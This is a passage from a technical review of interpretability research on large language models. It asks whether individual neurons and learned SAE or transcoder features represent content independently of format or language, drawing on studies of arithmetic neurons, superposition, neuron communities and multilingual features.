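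*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) shows that copying a hidden state from one problem to another in Llama-3-8B transfers different information at different layers. In one example, the source is a word problem for 5 + 3 and the target is one for 11 − 7. Replacing the target's final-token state with the source's at layer 13 or 14 makes 18 more likely, so the model is applying the source's addition to the target's numbers. From layer 15, the replacement starts to transfer the source's numbers too, and by layer 18 it makes the model answer 8, the source's result. A transfer at layer 18 or later can therefore supply the answer instead of changing which calculation the model performs. Naganna and colleagues replaced only selected neurons rather than the whole state, but those neurons are in layers 16 and above, so their replacements may also have transferred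 numbers or answers.

Naganna and colleagues planned a control that could help to settle this, in which the activations come from a problem with different operands. If the model then gave the other problem's answer, the transfer would be carrying a result, but if it solved its own problem correctly, the shared neurons would be switching on a general ability to do arithmetic. The paper's written results don't include the outcome of this control. They cover only transfers between matching problems and transfers to random neurons.

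Another useful control would take activations from a problem with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 in place of 14 + 18. If these repaired as many errors, the operands would not matter. The transfer would then be evidence that the formats share a way to represent answers, which is a weaker claim than that they share a way to calculate them.

### Different routes to the same neurons

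The claim that failures don't come from separate circuits also applies only to the part of the model that Naganna and colleagues tested. When the model fails a problem, its late neurons might have the wrong activations because earlier, form-specific processing passed them the wrong numbers or operation. Selecting neurons using correctly solved problems makes this harder to detect, because neurons that matter only when the model fails may never enter the rankings.

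The earlier layers seem to handle the forms differently. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) restricted how tokens exchange information in Llama-3-8B. For the first 15 layers, no token receives information about the specific numbers at other positions. The final token can then read from the others for two layers, after which it has to finish the calculation alone. Of the problems the full model solves, the table shows how many it still solves under these restrictions.

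| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols ("A + B =") | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| Verbal ("The sum of A and B is") | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python with variables | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The restricted model handles a direct request in words as well as symbols, so the difference seems to depend on how plainly the prompt states the sum. In the Python prompt, the model has to connect the variables `a` and `b` to their values, and in the word problem it has to infer the operation from the story. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these steps require additional components. They developed the restrictions on symbolic problems, so the failures show that the restricted computation is insufficient for the Python and word problems, but not how much the model's normal processing differs between formats.

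The pattern is similar for an even larger change of form, from text to images. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared five tasks, including arithmetic, in three models that accept both text and images. On average, the text and image versions of a task shared only 18% of their important attention heads and MLP neurons. The overlap was almost zero at the positions that held the data and 38% at the final position. Yet swapping the two versions' components at the final position had little effect on performance. Different sets of neurons can evidently do the same job, so low overlap is weak evidence that the calculations differ.

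### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The best evidence that single neurons calculate the same way across different kinds of prompt comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026). They found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", for example, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does something similar for weekdays and hours.

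They located the addition with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a subspace in which swapping activations between two prompts changes one chosen quantity. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could swap the output month almost perfectly, so the block seems to combine the two inputs. This is evidence about the calculation itself, which a transfer across all the late layers can't provide.

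Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in this block whose output vectors lie largely within the subspace for the result. For a neuron with output vector $v_i$ and a subspace $R$, the score is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

A neuron scores 1 if it writes only to the subspace and 0 if it writes nothing to it. A cut-off of 0.4, chosen by eye, selected 28 neurons for ordinary addition, about 0.2% of the layer. The same cut-off selected 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

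They tested the neurons by zeroing them, and also by zeroing every other MLP neuron in the layer:

| Task | Unmodified accuracy | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in the layer zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to all four tasks, though the calendar and clock results cover only questions that add at most one full cycle, such as 12 months. Zeroing these neurons also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, for example from 95% to 50% on one version of the weekday question.

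Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, the neurons with period 2 signal an even number and those with period 10 signal a number ending in 4. The longer periods help distinguish 14 from 24 or 34. Feucht and colleagues found similar activation patterns across the tasks. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", which both require 6 + 7. Similar activations on the same sums are much closer to form-invariance than a shared label is.

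The neurons don't behave the same way in every task, though. In ordinary addition, all 28 respond to both numbers through both their gate pattern and their input pattern. In the hours questions, 17 of them respond mainly to one number through the gate pattern and mainly to the other through the input pattern.

Patching between tasks also helps separate the calculation from the answer. Copying the result subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", even though the source prompt's answer was 14. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tended to produce 14 or 114. Counting answers that were off by 100, more than 60% of the transfers gave the expected sum. The two tasks therefore share an intermediate result, which the model converts into the kind of answer the prompt requires.

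These neurons could also be described as heuristics, since a neuron with a period of 10 responds to the result's remainder after division by 10. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of a larger collection of heuristics. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that separate groups of neurons produce each digit of the result. These descriptions overlap because the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit.

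Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and their cut-off probably missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the extra errors in addition involved large numbers. Their calendar and clock questions also change the subject as well as the form, and none of the tasks uses Python. But Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found groups of neurons for addition and multiplication in the same model without specifying any tasks in advance (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*), which suggests that such neurons are not specific to the tasks Feucht and colleagues chose.

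## Is a single neuron a sound unit of meaning?

Each of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found has a role that can be described in one sentence, such as tracking the last digit of a sum. Counting format-specific and format-agnostic neurons makes most sense if neurons in general have roles this simple. If a typical neuron has several unrelated roles, its entropy score averages over all of them and may not describe any of them accurately.

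### More features than neurons

The main reason to expect mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is Python" or "this word names a city". In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

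With three features and two dimensions, if the features are equally rare and equally important, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features that are present. To recover feature $i$, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with $w_i$, and a ReLU turns negative results into zero.

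| Features present | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out completely. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 5% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present on half of all inputs, that share rises to 57%.

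Larger networks have much more room for this, because a space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

Neither coordinate in the triangle represents a single feature. The first is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for the other two, and the second responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. Superposition thus produces polysemantic units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, and points out that this is not necessarily a failure of training.

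### Specific features, agnostic neurons

Superposition can make format-specific features look format-agnostic. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ReLU neurons in the middle, like an MLP block, that stored three of its features in two neurons as a kind of binary code. One feature activated both neurons, and the other two activated one each.

Suppose a language model used this code for three features: an apology in prose, the opening of a file in Python and a fraction in mathematical notation. Suppose also that each feature is present on 5% of the tokens in its own format and never occurs in the other two.

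| | Prose | Code | Notation | Effective number of forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opening a file | 0 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 0 | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| Neuron 1 (apology, file) | 5% | 5% | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 (apology, fraction) | 5% | 0 | 5% | 2 |

All three features are as format-specific as possible, but both neurons are active in two of the three forms. A neuron that was active for one feature from each form would get the maximum score.

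This kind of sharing may even be likely. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension, because they could not interfere with each other. Features of prose and features of code mostly don't occur together either, although code comments contain prose. The toy networks tended to represent such features in opposite directions. In a language model, a coordinate might similarly be +2 when a program opens a file and −2 when someone apologises. Yuan and Su's format entropy ignores the sign, so these would count as equal responses to code and prose.

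The toy networks used synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for the same patterns in seven Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found many neurons that each responded to a large set of unrelated word sequences. The models represented compounds such as "social security" with combinations of these neurons. Weight statistics also suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

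However, they also found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to respond to one general property of the text, such as being Python code. They caution that no available method could prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Still, the result fits the toy networks, which tended to represent their most important features with dedicated neurons and rarer or less important ones in superposition. Whether a text is Python matters for almost every token in it, while few texts contain modus ponens. A neuron labelled "Python" may therefore be a sounder unit of meaning than one labelled with a particular inference.

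### Do the axes mean anything?

For residual-stream coordinates there is a more basic problem, which is that the axes themselves may be arbitrary. Suppose two coordinates have the values (0, 2) on every prose text and (2, 0) on every code text. Each is active in only one form. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$x' = Rx, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

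The rotation changes the format entropy of both coordinates from the minimum to the maximum:

| | Prose | Code | Format entropy | Effective number of forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1, before | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordinate 2, before | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordinate 1, after | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Coordinate 2, after | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 2 |

The model can compute exactly the same thing with either pair. Suppose a neuron in the next MLP block has the input pattern $k = (3, -1)$. It matches code with a score of 6 and prose with a score of −2. If we rotate the input pattern too, it becomes $Rk = (2.83,\ 1.41)$. The score is then $2.83 \times 1.41 + 1.41 \times 1.41 = 6$ for code and $-2.83 \times 1.41 + 1.41 \times 1.41 = -2$ for prose, as before. This works for any rotation, because

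$$(Rk)\cdot(Rx) = k^{\top}R^{\top}Rx = k \cdot x$$

If we rotate everything that writes to the residual stream and everything that reads from it, the model's output stays the same. The stream's coordinates now have different entropy scores, even though the model still processes prose and code in the same way.

The same trick fails for MLP neurons because of the nonlinearity. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (0, 2). Their activations are also (0, 2). If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become (−1.41, 1.41), and the ReLU turns them into (0, 1.41). Rotating back gives (1, 1) instead of (0, 2). The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the model's behaviour depends on which directions the neurons occupy.

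Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. In their networks with ReLU neurons, when features were common, each represented feature had its own neuron. When features were very rare, each corresponded to a pair of neurons. The network with very rare features had ten features and five neurons. Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, so if every feature had its own pair, each neuron helped represent four features.

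This makes Tang and colleagues' MLP neurons a better choice of unit than Yuan and Su's coordinates. Yuan and Su also measured distances between whole activation vectors, which don't have this problem because rotation doesn't change them. The coordinates may not be completely arbitrary, though. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that quirks of optimisation can make some axes special, and the coordinates with massive activations clearly differ from the rest. A simple check would be to compute format entropy along random directions in the residual stream. If those directions scored much like the coordinates, there would be no reason to count coordinates in particular.

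### When clear examples mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of comparison on elements of BERT's final hidden state, which they call neurons. For each one, they collected the ten sentences from a dataset that activated it most strongly. Researchers often label a unit by looking for what such sentences have in common.

Neuron 221 looked easy to label in each of three datasets, but the label would have been different each time. The Quora questions that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with dates. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets. Across four datasets, the neurons studied showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

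Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The units were thus no more meaningful than random directions, as one would expect in a space without privileged axes. The result doesn't show that the same is true of MLP neurons.

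Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences also lie close together within each region, so the top ten sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Prose, Python and notation probably differ even more than four collections of English text do. A researcher who looked only at prose could give a unit a convincing label that is unrelated to what the unit does in code. Conversely, a unit whose top examples differ between formats may still represent one property that isn't obvious from any of the small samples.

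### A circuit of 200 neurons

Recent work has made a stronger case for MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers", where the correct next verb is "like" rather than "likes". They measured the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs.

They tested sets of neurons, which they call circuits, in two ways. A circuit is faithful if this difference remains when all other neurons are set to their average activations, and complete if the difference almost disappears when only the circuit's own neurons are set to their averages. A circuit of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests. They count a neuron at two token positions as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The whole model has about 459,000 neurons.

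Earlier studies had mostly found that circuits needed far fewer SAE features than neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this gap to two choices in those studies. The first was to use elements of the MLP block's output as the baseline, which need far larger circuits. The second was to rank units with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. When Arora and colleagues instead used a method that treats the model's nonlinearities as linear around each input, neurons did about as well as SAE features, so at least some of the apparent messiness of neurons came from how they were measured.

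Agreement in template sentences is a narrow task, and the templates contain only English prose. Arora and colleagues also tested a chat version of the model on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. From 257 neurons with large effects on this question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

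Two of the groups contain neurons that differ in how format-specific they are. In the "capital" group, an automatic method describes one neuron in layer 3 as specific to English and one in layer 4 as multilingual. The "state" group has a similar pair in layers 0 and 2. A model might naturally recognise the English word first and then convert it into something more general, but two pairs are weak evidence for this, and the questions were all in English.

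### Groups with spare members

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer mattered most for the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and split the resulting network into groups they call communities.

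They tested the communities on new prompts. Removing a community had to change the model's prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly intact. A third test checked that removing those layers' neurons altogether would have mattered. (Throughout, they kept a few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts.)

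One community of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers, which contain 86,016 in total, changed the predictions by a median of 0.05.

The researchers then removed different combinations of the six, with the other neurons in those layers already gone:

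| Neurons removed from the community | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest (layer 14) and one in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| These two and one in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

In some communities of neurons, even the strongest neuron is dispensable as long as the others are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because several neurons push towards the same outcome and only a few are needed. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

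Redundancy is a problem for studies that rank neurons by their individual effects, as Naganna and colleagues did for arithmetic, because a neuron can have almost no effect on its own and still belong to a group that the model depends on. Redundancy could also hide similarities in how the model processes two formats. For example, five neurons might all add similar vectors to the residual stream, with neurons 1 to 3 active in prose and neurons 3 to 5 active in code. Four of the five would be format-specific, so a study of single neurons would find mostly separate machinery, while a study of the group's total output would find that the group does the same job in both formats.

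The communities found so far leave most of the model's predictions unexplained. With at most 128 neurons per community, 10.3% of new prompts had a community that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with about 3% for a random baseline. When a single community had to account for at least 12 layers, the share fell to 3.3%. The researchers stress that their method can miss groups, for instance because it looks only at the last token of each prompt, so 10.3% is not an upper limit.

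It is also strongest for functions tied to a particular form. A language model sorted the communities by function, and 42% completed common phrases and another 20% suppressed particular tokens. A community for "an" has no counterpart in Python, and others complete HTML tags or LaTeX commands. Only 4% retrieved or computed something. One of these, a group of 42 neurons for multiplication, is more relevant to form-invariance. It supports prompts such as "2*8=", the factorisation of 799 into 17 and 47, and the conversion of 112 kilometres into 68 miles.

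### One main job?

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

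In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. The figures depend on how weak an activation the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. Cammarata gives the example of whether to group closely related idioms in two languages.

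Cammarata doesn't think much depends on that choice, but whether a neuron counts as format-specific does depend on it. If a neuron responds to an English idiom and to a French idiom with a similar meaning, an auditor who counts them as one job has already assumed that the neuron represents meaning rather than form. The 90% figure therefore can't show how many neurons are form-invariant.

If a neuron is active in both prose and code, recursive generalization predicts that its triggers in the two forms should usually be related, even if the connection is hard to find, while superposition predicts that they should often be unrelated and might never occur together. Annotators could test this by comparing a neuron's strongest examples in prose with its strongest examples in code. As a control, some of the comparisons would pair prose examples from one neuron with code examples from another, chosen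 at random.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of many small networks (experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0 per token, perplexity would rise by about 6%.

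Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's strong activations by which other neurons caused them and which ones they affected. Most neurons had only one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire on a passage. But the passages used for comparison were random text, which made the test fairly easy. The description "Python code" might pass it even for a neuron that responds only to loops.

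Their results also suggest that most of the activations LAPE counts may be too weak to matter much. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. LAPE counts every positive gate value, and about a quarter of all gate values were positive in the distribution-overlap study. Calculating entropy from only the strongest few percent of activations might give a more useful score.

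### How far does the evidence for clean neurons extend?

The sparsity result comes from a single model. A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Each neuron could still have a clear role, but a person could not read an explanation with 286,000 parts.

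The follow-up also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. If a router sent most Python tokens to one expert, that expert's neurons would look specific to Python even if they would respond just as strongly to prose. The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

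The choice of texts matters too, as it did for BERT. Responding to the Goodfire studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the descriptions come from and suggests testing them on unusual inputs such as nonsense text, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description based mostly on English prose could be accurate for such prose but fail on notation.

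### What a neuron adds

Most of this debate concerns what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes to two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the same token, "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

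Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against a strong version of superposition. A neuron's output vector is fixed. If a neuron contributed with the same sign to both apologies in prose and file handling in code, it would have to add both concepts each time, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The estimate depends on how well their method recognises concepts in an output vector.

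They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The "an" community was similarly redundant, since no single neuron was essential but all six pushed the model towards the same kind of word.

The "John" neuron would fail a test of form-invariance based only on its activations, because it responds to different content in different contexts. It would pass a test based on its output, because it has the same effect each time. The two tests would also give different results for a neuron that made the token "0" more likely both when a Python loop was about to start counting and when a sentence was about to state the freezing point of water.

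## Do learned features separate form from content better than neurons?

If some neurons mix several roles, researchers can try to describe the same activity using units that each have one role. The features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are meant to be such units.

An SAE computes feature activations $f$ from an activation vector $x$, then uses them to rebuild the vector:

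$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features can replace the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic.

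### Why features might be purer

In the earlier example of superposition, opening a file in Python and a fraction in notation each activated a different neuron, while an apology in prose activated both, giving the vector (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this vector by activating the file and fraction features at 1 each, for a total of 2. It could also learn an apology feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71), which needs an activation of only 1.41. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, so training favours the separate apology feature. The SAE then has three format-specific features, whereas the two neurons each responded to two formats.

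The same arithmetic can also lead an SAE to mix form and content. Suppose a model represents modus ponens with one direction and Python with another, perpendicular to it. Modus ponens written in Python again gives (1, 1), and the penalty again favours a single feature, "modus ponens in Python". An SAE would need 24 features to represent the 18 concepts and six forms in Yuan and Su's benchmark separately, with two active on every text. One feature for every combination would take 108, but only one would be active on each text, and an SAE with 65,000 features has room for them. So an SAE could contain many form-specific features even if the model represents form and content separately.

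Feature splitting occurs when several narrow features replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive wherever a narrower one covers the same case. A feature for conditional reasoning might then be active on prose and notation but inactive on Python, and its entropy score would suggest a preference for certain forms. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neither problem appears in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training can cause both.

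### Features for single languages

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapts LAPE to SAE features in a method called SAE-LAPE. It used text in 15 languages and an SAE with about 131,000 features for each of the 16 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 1B. The method keeps features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and at least 98% of texts in some language. A feature then counts as language-specific if its activation probability is more than twice as high in one language as in any other. Of about two million features, 540 qualified. They were mostly in the middle to late layers, as were the neurons LAPE selected in the same model.

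Despite the method's name, the selection rule as described has no entropy cut-off. A feature active on 30% of Thai tokens and 14% of tokens in each other language would qualify as a Thai feature, even though its effective number of languages would be 14.6 out of 15.

The 10% requirement also makes some of the features' labels misleading. A language model wrote each label from the 40 examples that activated the feature most strongly. It labeled one Korean feature as being about King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, and one Thai feature as being about the word "Thailand". These topics can't account for a tenth of all tokens in ordinary text, so the features must also be active on much else in those languages. A label based on the strongest examples will miss many weaker activations, which fits the labels' average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64.

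To compare features with neurons, the researchers subtracted a multiple of each feature's direction from the MLP output at every token, and did the same with the output vectors of LAPE's neurons. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language, and the effect was more confined to that language than when they suppressed neurons. They take this as evidence that features are less polysemantic. However, SAE-LAPE selects only features assigned to one language, while a LAPE neuron can belong to several. Intervening on the single-language neurons found by the distribution-overlap method also did very little damage to other languages, so the stricter selection rule could explain at least part of the difference.

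Counting active features also identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard program for this task, while counting neurons worked poorly. But in Gemma 2, features and neurons performed about equally well overall.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten languages, they scored a feature by its mean activation in that language minus the average of its means in the other nine. In most languages, one feature per layer scored far above the rest. Removing the directions of a language's top two features from the residual stream raised prediction error much more in that language than in others.

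Their score does not require a feature to be exclusive to one language. A feature with a mean of 9 in French and Spanish and 0 elsewhere scores 8 for French, which ranks it above a feature with a mean of 7 in French alone. Similar overlap occurred in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. Removing the French features in those layers also affected Spanish.

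The features respond to context as well as to individual tokens. When Deng and colleagues put a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. Deng and colleagues argue that superposition makes language-specific neurons unreliable, but they did not test whether neurons respond to context in the same way.

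### Features shared across languages

A clearer test of form-invariance keeps the content the same and changes the language. In a test Anthropic describes, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and they triggered a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This figure is only relative, so the proportions could be 21% and 10%, or 85% and 40%.

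Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured how much features are shared across languages at different depths. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. For each transcoder feature, they counted the short sequences in each language on which it was active and calculated the entropy of the counts, which is higher when the feature's activity is spread more evenly across languages. In the 12-layer models, entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, but 4-layer models did not.

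The pattern also appeared in a 12-layer model trained without any English, where it peaked in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't depend on English serving as an internal language for other languages.

High entropy alone doesn't show that content is shared, so Harrasse and colleagues also traced the features behind predictions for particular sentences, including English, French and German versions of a sentence about the four seasons. They found clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers. Circuits for determiners, such as "the", stayed largely language-specific, perhaps because choosing a determiner depends on the language's grammar.

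### What the features leave out

Learned features reproduce a model's activations only approximately. Lindsey and colleagues included the missing part in their analysis as "error nodes", which they couldn't interpret. They obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They tested their explanations by changing features and checking whether the original model responded as predicted.

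The reconstruction error can be large. In *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), published transcoders reproduced 54% to 68% of the variance in the MLP output at layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, and published SAEs reproduced 78% to 88%. If the error differs between forms, it can distort comparisons between them. Suppose an SAE reproduces 90% of the variance on prose and 50% on mathematical notation. Even if the model processed both in the same way, the features would miss much of its activity on notation, and some shared features could look specific to prose.

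Training text is one likely source of uneven error. An SAE gains little from learning features for a form that is rare in its training text. The Llama SAEs in the SAE-LAPE study were trained mostly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, but the study also tested languages such as Thai and Korean. The Gemma SAEs were trained mainly on English, which might explain why they had no clear advantage over neurons at identifying languages. The study also suggests that English features may be narrower because English dominates the training text. If so, fewer of them would meet the 10% requirement. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this imbalance by training their transcoders on equal amounts of each language.

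### Many features are copies of neurons

Features may also differ less from neurons than their numbers suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features in 13 transcoders, for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with the neurons they replace. A gated neuron has two input patterns, so they used the sum of the two for positive activations and the difference for negative ones. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if both its input and output directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones a similarity of 0.)

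In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of all features in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model. But they were active much more often than other features, and accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers, where neurons may be more polysemantic.

Neuron features also make up much of what transcoders learn reliably. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about a million features each, only 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and almost half of those were neuron features. Most of the dictionary therefore depends on the random starting weights, so a count of "French features" or "Python features" could include many that would not reappear in another training run.

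A learned feature that copies a neuron can still get a different specificity score from the neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature of this kind was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of tokens in both prose and code, and its copy is active on 2% of prose tokens and 18% of code tokens. The effective number of forms would be 2.0 for the neuron and 1.4 for the feature, only because the feature is inactive where the neuron is weakly active. Raising the neuron's activation threshold might lower its number in the same way.

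Features seem better than neurons at picking out narrow patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for features and almost never for neurons. They are unsure how much the model uses such features. They also did not test whether language-specific features tend to be copies of neurons, because most of their data was in English.

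### Splitting a unit into parts

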